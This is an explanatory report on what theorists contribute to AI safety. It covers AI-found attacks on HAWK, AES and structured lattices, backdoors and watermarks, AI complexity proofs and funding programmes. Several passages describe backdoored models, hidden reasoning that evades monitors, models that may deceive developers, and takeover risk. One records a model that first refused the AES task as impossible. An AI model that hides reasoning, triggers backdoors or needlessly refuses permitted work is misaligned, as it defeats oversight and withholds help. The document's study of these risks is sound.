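A full record of training would be far larger than the model, so Eric Neyman of the centre asks whether a short digest would be enough. In the abstract version of his question, $x$ stands for the training data and random choices and is $n^2$ bits long, while $f(x)$ is the trained model and is $n$ bits long. Some properties of the model may depend only on $f(x)$ but be practical to compute only for someone who knows $x$. Neyman asks whether one can always efficiently compute a digest of $x$, of length proportional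 to $n$, that makes the same properties practical to compute.

Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$, let $x$ be a very long whole number, and let

$$f(x) = b^x \bmod N$$

for a suitable base $b$. The properties to compute are the values of $c^x \bmod N$ for other bases $c$. Anyone who knows $x$ can compute them quickly by repeated squaring.

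A short digest does exist, because the powers repeat every $(p-1)(q-1)$ steps. With $N = 33$, this is $2 \times 10 = 20$. If $x = 1{,}234{,}567$, the digest is 7, the remainder when $x$ is divided by 20, and $5^x$ and $5^7$ both equal 14 modulo 33. But when $N$ is large, nobody knows how to find $(p-1)(q-1)$ without factoring $N$, and Aaronson sees no other short digest that would work. The example would fail against quantum computers, which can factor efficiently.

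Even if the counterexample holds, it rules out only a method that works for every possible training procedure. A function built around RSA has little in common with gradient descent, so the digest might still exist for real models.

Work on trained networks is at an early stage. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The centre also has to deal with real inputs, such as the questions people will ask a chatbot, which are known only from examples and can't be written down exactly as a Gaussian distribution can. He thinks it is safe to learn about these inputs by sampling, because nothing has shaped them to fool the model's developers, whereas training may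 have shaped the model to do so.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. For a neural network, finding the phenomenon means training the network. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that the centre will find out within six to twelve months.

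## AI systems attacking the assumptions behind the proofs

Most of the theorems on backdoors and watermarks depend on hardness assumptions, which people test by trying to break them. In 2026 AI models began doing this too, and by December they had found better attacks on several cryptographic systems and on a family of lattice problems closely related to LWE.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes, and HAWK was the only one based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026). To break it, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Earlier work had shown that this would be easier for an attacker who found an unusual symmetry, a way of mapping the lattice onto itself other than the obvious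 ones. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. Two copies examined the decisive idea, and one made it work after the other had rejected it too early. The human supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

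The attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256 from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$. At a billion steps per second, this cuts the time from almost 600 years to less than five minutes. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a target for codebreakers. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains impractical against the larger versions intended for use. Restoring their planned level of security would have meant doubling the key size, which would have made HAWK much less appealing. The designers learned of the attack in June and later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block.

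The other main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encryption with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is. The best attacks of this type on seven rounds store partial results in an enormous table. At one stage, the attacker had to look up each of 256 guesses. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single look-up is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further improvements the attack became 200 to 800 times faster. It is still impractical, because the attacker needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen messages. Collecting them at a billion per second would take more than $10^{15}$ years.

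At first the model refused to try, replying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After several messages urging it to look for something new, it found the main idea in three days.

Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack needs $2^{105}$ messages, so nobody can run it. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in this kind of research.

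### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients. The structured variants derive many equations from one, which makes keys much shorter. For example, the row $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ also gives the rows $(-4, 1, 2, 3)$, $(-3, -4, 1, 2)$ and $(-2, -3, -4, 1)$. Each row shifts the previous one to the right and changes the sign of the number that wraps around. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's standards for exchanging keys and signing documents, use blocks of $n = 256$ such rows and arrange a few of these blocks in a grid whose size depends on the rank, $k$.

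For any fixed $k$, the new algorithm takes

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers. This grows far more slowly than an exponential function, but the hidden constants can make it useless at practical sizes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an old method takes $2^n$ steps and a new one takes $n^{20\log_2 n}$. At $n = 256$, the new method needs $2^{1280}$ steps and the old one only $2^{256}$. At $n = 4{,}096$, the new method is ahead, with $2^{2880}$ steps against $2^{4096}$. Designers who want more security from ML-KEM or ML-DSA increase $k$ and leave $n$ at 256, so they never reach the sizes where such a method would win.

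Reports differ on what the attack would require. NPR reported that it needs a quantum computer with at least $2^{1000}$ qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. In CIRG's statement, $2^{1000}$ is a number of operations, and the attack would actually take far more, even against the smallest versions of the two standards. CIRG's account is more trustworthy because the group made the estimate itself, with some help from AI models. The number of operations doesn't determine the number of qubits, since each qubit can take part in many operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) puts the requirement at billions of reliable qubits, still far more than any existing machine has.

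The algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time either, so cryptographers can still assume that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves these structured problems. But the result contradicts the stronger belief that solving them takes close to exponential time.

CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The group regards the other findings as meaningful evidence that systems based on unstructured lattices are secure. Anthropic says it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

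CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources it needs at real key sizes. In its statement, CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers, use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and take slightly less than exponential time.

### The reviewers and the alarm

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 members. They include Kalai and Vaikuntanathan, their MIT colleague Ryan Williams, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Chris Peikert of the blockchain company Algorand. All take part in a personal capacity. The Block reports that the group advises on how to disclose a newly found weakness, tell the people affected and prepare for the next one.

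Anthropic gave several members its lattice results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Their assessment, published the same day as the papers, recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose schemes are easy to replace.

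The public knew none of this during the last week of November, when many people feared AI companies had broken the encryption that protects the internet. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's new website without explanation, and the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. He then wrote that the group was independent and that he had not meant to announce anything.

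Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, told the public before the release that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. Afterwards, he asked why Anthropic had left this to people like him and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts quoted by CNN also blamed the lack of information for undue panic online and in boardrooms. The two weeks of confidential review were useful because they let the group immediately publish an estimate of the resources the attack would require. But Anthropic could have said which systems were unaffected without revealing the algorithm.

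Reports of further breaks are still rumours. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back important cryptographic results, but was much less confident about what they were. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) distinguished a coming theoretical result, which he had specific information about, from "endless rumors" of breaks that would be dangerous if real. One rumour was that a company could quickly factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Aaronson later said that what he considered almost certain fell far short of such a break, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

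On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change to quantum-resistant encryption. It cited recent mathematical discoveries but didn't specify which systems they affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The warning shows that the government takes the research seriously, but it doesn't confirm any particular rumour.

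Ten days before the lattice papers appeared, Peikert called on AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG makes a similar request and also asks how much effort went into each attempt.

Failed attacks matter because they are the evidence for hardness assumptions. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10% chance that a practical attack on some problem exists, and that a model would find it half the time. If a company reports that the model tried and failed, the chance that an attack exists falls to $0.05/0.95$, or about 5%. If the company reports nothing, the cryptographer can't tell whether the model failed, never tried or found something that the company is keeping secret.

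### What each safety result assumes

The table compares the main results on backdoors and watermarks with the attacks that Anthropic published in 2026. "Not addressed" means only that those attacks concern other problems. It is not evidence that an AI model has tried the problem in question and failed.

| Safety result | Assumption | Effect of Anthropic's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, hidden from black-box testers | One-way functions exist | None, since other signature schemes can replace HAWK |
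| Backdoor in random Fourier features, hidden from white-box testers | CLWE, which is at least as hard as plain LWE | None; confidence in unstructured lattices has grown |
| Backdoor in ReLU networks, hidden from white-box testers | Sparse PCA, which rests on planted clique | Not addressed |
| 2026 collision backdoor: auditors can barely detect it | None | None |
| 2026 collision backdoor: outsiders cannot find collisions | Worst-case lattice problems | None on unstructured lattices |
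| Backdoor in obfuscated models | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions | Not addressed |
| Undetectable watermark for unedited text | Pseudorandom functions | None; the AES attack covers only seven of ten rounds |
| Undetectable watermark that survives random edits | A strong form of LPN, or LPN and planted XOR | Not addressed |

If an assumption turned out to be false, the proof would no longer guarantee that the construction works, though it might still work. Better codebreaking would help people looking for backdoors and harm people relying on watermarks.

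If someone broke the signature scheme in Snoogle's loan classifier, a bank that can read the weights could take the public checking key from them, forge a signature and set off the backdoor, which would prove that it exists. A criminal with a copy of the model could do the same. A bank that can only query the model would probably still find nothing, because it wouldn't know the checking key. Snoogle could use a different signature scheme in its next model, as long as one-way functions exist, but it couldn't change the models it had already sold. The US agencies warn that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, according to Anews' *Major US tech firms back government push for post-quantum encryption* (2026). An auditor could similarly keep old copies of models and retest them whenever a new attack appears.

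In the Fourier-feature backdoor, the secret direction is also the key to using the backdoor, so an algorithm that found the direction would expose the backdoor and let anyone use it. An efficient algorithm for planted clique would remove the evidence that the ReLU backdoor is hidden, and the hardness of lattice problems couldn't replace that evidence.

If the lattice problems became easy, the 2026 collision backdoor would still be hard to detect, but outsiders might be able to find collisions in any network of this kind, including honest ones. The key would then no longer give its holder an advantage.

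An attack on the pseudorandom function behind a watermark could let people without the key detect the watermark, remove it or add it to their own writing. The developer could choose a new function for future text but not for text already published. If LPN were easy to solve, the detector for Christ and Gunn's watermark would still work, but people without the key might also be able to detect the watermark. Someone who found the hidden parity checks could also choose edits that violate as many of them as possible.

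An observer can try every possible parity check for Christ and Gunn's codes in only about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, even on an ordinary computer. This weakness is comparable to the one Anthropic found in structured lattices. Planted XOR is also not a standard assumption, and an early form of it was false. Of the results in the table, this watermark therefore seems the most vulnerable to a sustained search by AI models.

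Structured lattices matter more for programs that calculate with encrypted data, because efficient versions of fully homomorphic encryption usually rely on them. Głuch and colleagues used this kind of encryption to construct their transferable attacks. Theoretical constructions can use unstructured lattices instead, but they are considerably slower. According to The Block, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded to the November papers by calling for other mathematical foundations for programs that calculate with encrypted data, "at least as a backup".

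Freivalds' test for matrix products, the method for correcting linear functions and the basic theorem on debate don't use hardness assumptions, so no attack on such an assumption can affect them.

### AI-produced proofs in complexity theory

AI models have also been proving that some problems are hard. On 23 November Anthropic published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, and OpenAI published its own about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

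The determinant and the permanent are two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a $13 \times 13$ table, each formula has more than six billion terms. The determinant has efficient shortcuts, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size $n$.

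Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as

$$\exp\bigl(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\bigr),$$

while OpenAI's has the exponent $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. These bounds exceed every polynomial, but only just. Without the constant hidden in the notation, Anthropic's bound overtakes $n^3$ only once $\ln n$ is above 27, when $n$ is more than 500 billion. The best known method for the permanent takes about $2^n$ steps.

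Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written programs have confirmed Anthropic's proof, but it found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Anthropic's own documentation says that no human mathematician has checked the proof, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. It also says that Lean checks the formal statement, which might not capture everything the paper claims. Aaronson now assumes that proofs from the two companies are correct unless he learns otherwise.

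The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a similar status. It has passed Lean's proof checker, and Williams is examining it with Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis. According to Enter.co, the three stressed that their participation should not count as certification.

Neither result proves any assumption in the table. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, and even P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances, not just on the worst ones. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and he raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

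Another claim by OpenAI is relevant to checking an untrusted computation. On 24 November the company published a proof that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps and that no method can do fundamentally better. Freivalds' test checks a product in about $n^2$ steps. Until then, nobody had ruled out that multiplying could be almost as fast as checking. If the proof is correct, checking will always be faster for large matrices, by a factor of about ten for $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors.

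All this weakens one argument for recruiting theorists into AI safety, which is that they can prove theorems others can't. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI's October release included a proof. Her husband, Aaronson, reports that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but could imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. Paturi also thinks human creativity will remain central to guiding research, while Impagliazzo worries that people may be left mainly to verify what AI systems discover, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

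In AI safety, deciding what to prove has often been a bigger obstacle than proving it. Valiant's conjecture was stated precisely 47 years before the models proved it, but nobody has stated precisely what it means for an AI system to do what people want. A model could propose a definition, and Lean could then confirm that a system satisfies it. But someone would still have to judge whether the definition describes the behaviour people want, and a developer who leaves that judgement to the model is trusting the system that the proof was supposed to check. Theorists who are good at finding flaws in plausible definitions may therefore remain useful for longer than those who are mainly good at proving theorems.

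## Programmes that brought theorists into AI safety

Since 2022, research institutes, charities and the British government have set up programmes to recruit theorists. The first were small. The Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* mentions technical meetings on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and 2023, and a grants programme that funds projects including cryptographic tools for safe AI.

### The Simons Institute

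The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, at the University of California, Berkeley, hosts visiting researchers for programmes that each focus on one subject. In August 2023 it held a workshop on large language models and transformers, the type of neural network these models use. The first-day speakers listed in Nuit Blanche (2023) came mostly to discuss what the models could do and how to make them reliable.

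The institute returned to the subject with a special programme lasting the whole 2024–25 academic year. IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, co-organised the second half, announced for January to May 2025 (IVADO 2024). Safety was only one of its themes. The organisers wanted to know how anyone can be sure that a model will do what it is intended to do, and whether one can identify with certainty why it gave a particular answer, but IVADO also lists fairness and the law among the subjects. The first of the three spring workshops in IVADO's *Les grands modèles de langage et les transformeurs* dealt with cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience, and the second with the future of language models.

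The autumn half included a workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright. In a lecture on these subjects, listed by Class Central as *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song called for an approach to AI safety based on scientific evidence.

The third spring workshop, "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs", took place from 14 to 18 April 2025. Yoshua Bengio and Siva Reddy of the Montreal institute Mila organised it with Sasha Rush of Cornell and Umesh Vazirani of the Simons Institute. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes the workshop as "futuristic" because its main question was how to keep a superintelligent language model safe. The organisers suggested comparing the Bayesian view of the problem, in which a system should keep track of how probable different explanations of its data are, with the reinforcement learning view, in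 which it learns whatever behaviour earns a reward.

Only five of the 23 speakers had worked on the backdoors, watermarks, debate protocols or heuristic explanations that cryptographers and complexity theorists have contributed to AI safety. They were Goldwasser, Barak, Irving, Hilton and Georgios Piliouras. Most of the others were machine learning researchers, who spoke about topics such as jailbreaks, monitoring and negotiation between models.

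It is hard to trace any paper to that week. Piliouras spoke about efficient debate, a subject on which he, Brown-Cohen and Irving had published theorems in 2023. Irving asked whether methods like debate can give asymptotic guarantees. The paper on prover-estimator debate appeared the same year, but he had been working on debate since 2018. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) says the consortium paid for 32 professors and students to come from across Canada, and that some participants hoped to build "new bridges between AI safety and cryptography", but it names no research that began there.

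IVADO planned another semester for autumn 2025, on the risks of autonomous AI agents. On 30 April 2026, the Simons Institute and a technology policy group at Berkeley held an afternoon policy workshop, which Outgoing's *Governance at the Technological Frontier* describes as an attempt to work out how research becomes regulation. Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop* lists its two questions as how researchers can get more of what they know to policymakers, and which kinds of regulation can keep up with rapid technological change. California state senator Jerry McNerney and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had worked on science policy in the Biden White House, gave the two keynotes.

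The institute's clearest contribution to the theory came from employing Greg Głuch, a postdoctoral researcher who works with Goldwasser. His papers include the one on watermarks, defences and transferable attacks and the one separating two kinds of defence by the computation they need. Papers like these take longer to write than a five-day workshop allows, and a post that lasts for years gives a researcher that time.

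### A reading group and a conference workshop

Goldwasser, Kalai, Jonathan Shafer and Vaikuntanathan run a reading group on ML and cryptography. In October 2025 Głuch presented three of his results there and drew a practical lesson from each. From the theorem on filters, he concluded that auditors need access to a model's weights, because filters that treat the model as a black box cannot achieve alignment. A week later Neekon Vafa presented the statistically undetectable backdoor, nine months before he and his co-authors published it.

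The group has also heard a survey of cryptographic watermarks and a talk on proofs for checking an analyst's conclusions with little data. The second ended with an open discussion of whether similar proofs could verify AI systems.

Another talk was about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods. The speaker, with colleagues at Georgia Tech and OpenAI, treats this as a classification problem. A model that can't reliably distinguish a false statement from a true one will sometimes produce the false one, and most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 20% sure of its best guess gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If the test also took away a point for every wrong answer, the model would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it would do better to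 answer "I don't know". The researchers propose revising existing tests to reward models for abstaining when they are unsure.

This explanation uses learning theory and no cryptography. It shows what theorists can add, since it replaces a vague complaint about a model with a statement that people can prove things about. But the group's organisers had all worked on related questions already, so the group seems to have done more to keep an existing community in touch than to recruit a new one.

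A workshop at STOC, one of the main annual conferences in theoretical computer science, was aimed at a wider audience. It took place in Salt Lake City from 22 to 24 June 2026. According to STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, recent progress in generative AI has "largely proceeded without engaging with" the foundations that theorists developed. The organisers asked how to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, how to tell whether content is AI-generated, and how to align AI with the differing preferences of a society. They argued that theory already helps with such problems, and that cryptography, learning theory, statistics and social choice theory (the study of how groups combine their members' preferences) have produced "concrete, practical tools" for AI.

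### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the largest public programme, the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, it opened applications on 30 July 2025 and closed them six weeks later. The fund began with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year.

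UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately chosen research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists them from most theoretical to most empirical, with information theory and cryptography first and computational complexity second.

UK AISI's cryptography agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, sets out a list of problems, which gives theorists somewhere to start. One group of problems concerns steganography. Developers can monitor an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this fails if the system hides a second message in that text. Strong methods of hiding messages usually need deeper circuits than a language model can run internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them or whether training would push it to. UK AISI also asks what to do with weak evidence. For example, a model might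 occasionally translate its hidden reasoning into plain language but also produce many false confessions, and someone would have to tell the real translations from the false ones.

The backdoor problems follow directly from earlier papers. Christiano and colleagues had to construct an artificial class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and UK AISI asks for a natural one. UK AISI also asks for an undetectable backdoor that doesn't depend on the cosines in the 2022 construction. The collision backdoor of 2026 partly meets this second request, though it gives the key holder a different power. The discovery can't be credited to the fund, because Vafa presented it four months before UK AISI announced the first grants.

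At the end of October 2025, UK AISI held an invitation-only conference in London with FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited software verification specialists and said a core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory and other fields to work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before".

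Irving was the institute's chief scientist, and in his keynote he left open how much such experts would be needed. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* summarises his distinction between two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, and developers must assume that something is working against them. In "Basinland", they need to steer training towards a region of good behaviour, where the model will tend to stay. Irving said that nobody knows which world we are in, and that the answer may depend on how developers train and use their systems.

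Cryptographers have more to offer in Adversaria, because their proofs cover every strategy an opponent might use. In Basinland, a theory of how training works would probably be more useful. In a statement published by UK AISI, Goldwasser, one of the fund's expert advisers, argues for provable guarantees because AI is "an attractive target to adversarial attacks". This is a good reason to want them in either world, since criminals will attack even harmless AI systems.

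The fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60 of them, roughly one in 13 of all applications. New partners had meanwhile raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. DSIT's press release of 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, adds that the winners came from eight countries.

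OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money in an independent AI alignment research fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said it would have no influence on which projects the fund chose, and names cryptography and computational complexity among the fields in its portfolio.

The three projects that UK AISI chose to show the range of its grants come from other fields. Economists at Yale and MIT will study incentives for AI systems, including what happens if developers make a system forget things. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This resembles an interactive proof only loosely, because the checker is a trained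 model.

The government had promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### A larger organisation

Irving and colleagues from UK AISI's alignment team have since founded a non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that they launched it as Sequent in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant the following month. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calls it its largest AI safety grant ever. The grant is more than four times the total of the Alignment Project, although $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and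 how much computing power Resolution needs, according to the organisation's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

Resolution wants to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to use AI models for much of the research. Its founders hope to prove asymptotic guarantees that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training is long enough and uses enough data. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks. Their theorems will make assumptions about training, and Resolution will then run experiments to try to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. For instance, a debate protocol that is safe when both debaters play optimally may not be safe if training doesn't produce optimal play.

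The founders write that several non-profits work on the theory of alignment, and that none has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They have an interest in saying so, since they are arguing for a bigger organisation, but the published record gives little reason to disagree. Even the Alignment Research Center, which has some of the most developed ideas, has its best results on networks with random weights.

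Resolution also decided against joining an AI company. Its founders think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They add that "it is easier to be loud from the outside" if they find only obstacles to alignment.

### Three careers

Scott Aaronson had spent most of his career on quantum computing when OpenAI recruited him in 2022. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, helped persuade him that safety differs from the rest of AI research because "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough. Aaronson took two years' leave from the University of Texas at Austin and devised his watermark soon after joining OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out.

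After his leave, Aaronson began to build his own group. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he announced a grant from Open Philanthropy and said he was already working with two doctoral students and several undergraduates. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. The group's clearest result so far is the theorem on random neural networks, which Aaronson proved with John Dunbar, an undergraduate. The theorem is a preliminary step towards answering Christiano's no-coincidence question, but does not answer it.

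The group is also interested in why models often behave well on inputs unlike any in their training data. Learning theorists explained in the 1980s why a model that does well on its training examples should do well on new examples of the same kind, but no comparable theory exists for examples of a different kind. Aaronson regards alignment as a problem of this sort, because any model that a reputable company releases will have described itself during testing as wanting to be helpful and harmless, but may not keep acting that way afterwards.

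A reader of Aaronson's blog worried that theorists were reshaping their research to make it look important, and asked why proofs should be more useful in AI safety than engineering. Aaronson answered that theory had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding out whether it could do something similar for alignment. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, and that without theory he could offer "just" moral philosophy or political advocacy. His answer explains why one theorist would try this work, but gives little basis for deciding how much funders should spend on it.

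Boaz Barak, affiliated with both Harvard and OpenAI, spoke at the April 2025 workshop about making models safer by giving them more computing time when they answer. Participants discussed this mainly as a way to monitor models after release. A company can use such a method even if nobody has proved a theorem about it. Barak's main theoretical contributions came earlier, with the limits on obfuscation in 2001 and the impossibility theorem for strong watermarks in 2023.

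Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's student, has worked in more kinds of institution than either of them. He and Wiblin published his 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series on the risks of advanced AI, with an account of his career. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. He founded the Alignment Research Center, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and still advises the agency. He now leads the centre again and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

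Reinforcement learning from human feedback has probably had a larger effect on real systems than anything else these three have produced, since it helped make ChatGPT possible. It doesn't rest on a hardness assumption or a complexity theorem. Christiano's theoretical work on debate, backdoors and heuristic arguments has opened several new research questions but has had no comparable practical effect. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures, calls the centre's research a backup plan in case today's methods completely fail.

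Christiano thinks it may be needed soon. In the lectures he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build the technology as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but sees a high risk within three years. Many doctoral students take longer than that to finish a thesis, so if he is right, the slow pace of academic recruitment is a serious drawback.

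### What came out of the programmes

Most of the important papers are older than the programmes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and the first undetectable backdoors and the work on heuristic arguments appeared in 2022. By the time the Simons Institute's special year began in autumn 2024, theorists had also published undetectable watermarks, pseudorandom codes and the first theorems on doubly-efficient debate. The success of these papers may well have encouraged funders to set up programmes, so impressive publications by speakers or grant holders are weak evidence of what a programme added.

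Jobs and long grants have a better record than meetings. Aaronson developed a watermark after OpenAI hired him, and his grant supported a group where an undergraduate could work on a new question. Workshops may still have effects that don't appear in papers, such as a conversation that leads someone to change fields. It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its publications, because it made its first grants only in February 2026.

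At the UK AISI conference in October 2025, Aaronson told an audience of potential recruits that after several years he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only "a collection of vignettes". The STOC organisers sounded much more confident eight months later, when they wrote that theory already yields practical tools.

Both can be right, since a few useful tools don't amount to a method for finding more, but Aaronson's description fits the evidence from cryptography and complexity theory better. Watermarking is the best evidence for the organisers' view, since Google and Anthropic both use versions of Aaronson's idea. A second example from these fields that companies use on their largest models is much harder to find. Undetectable backdoors are mainly a warning, proofs of a model's output are still too slow for everyday use, and nobody has trained a leading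 model with prover-estimator debate. The organisers also counted tools from statistics and social choice theory, and they were trying to persuade other theorists to join them.

He expects theory to play a smaller part than experiment, even in the areas where it can help. He also thinks the obstacles go beyond a shortage of theorists, because his group is short of suitable problems too. He has asked alignment researchers to treat the group as a "consulting shop" and send it any question from their work that a theorist might be able to state precisely and solve.
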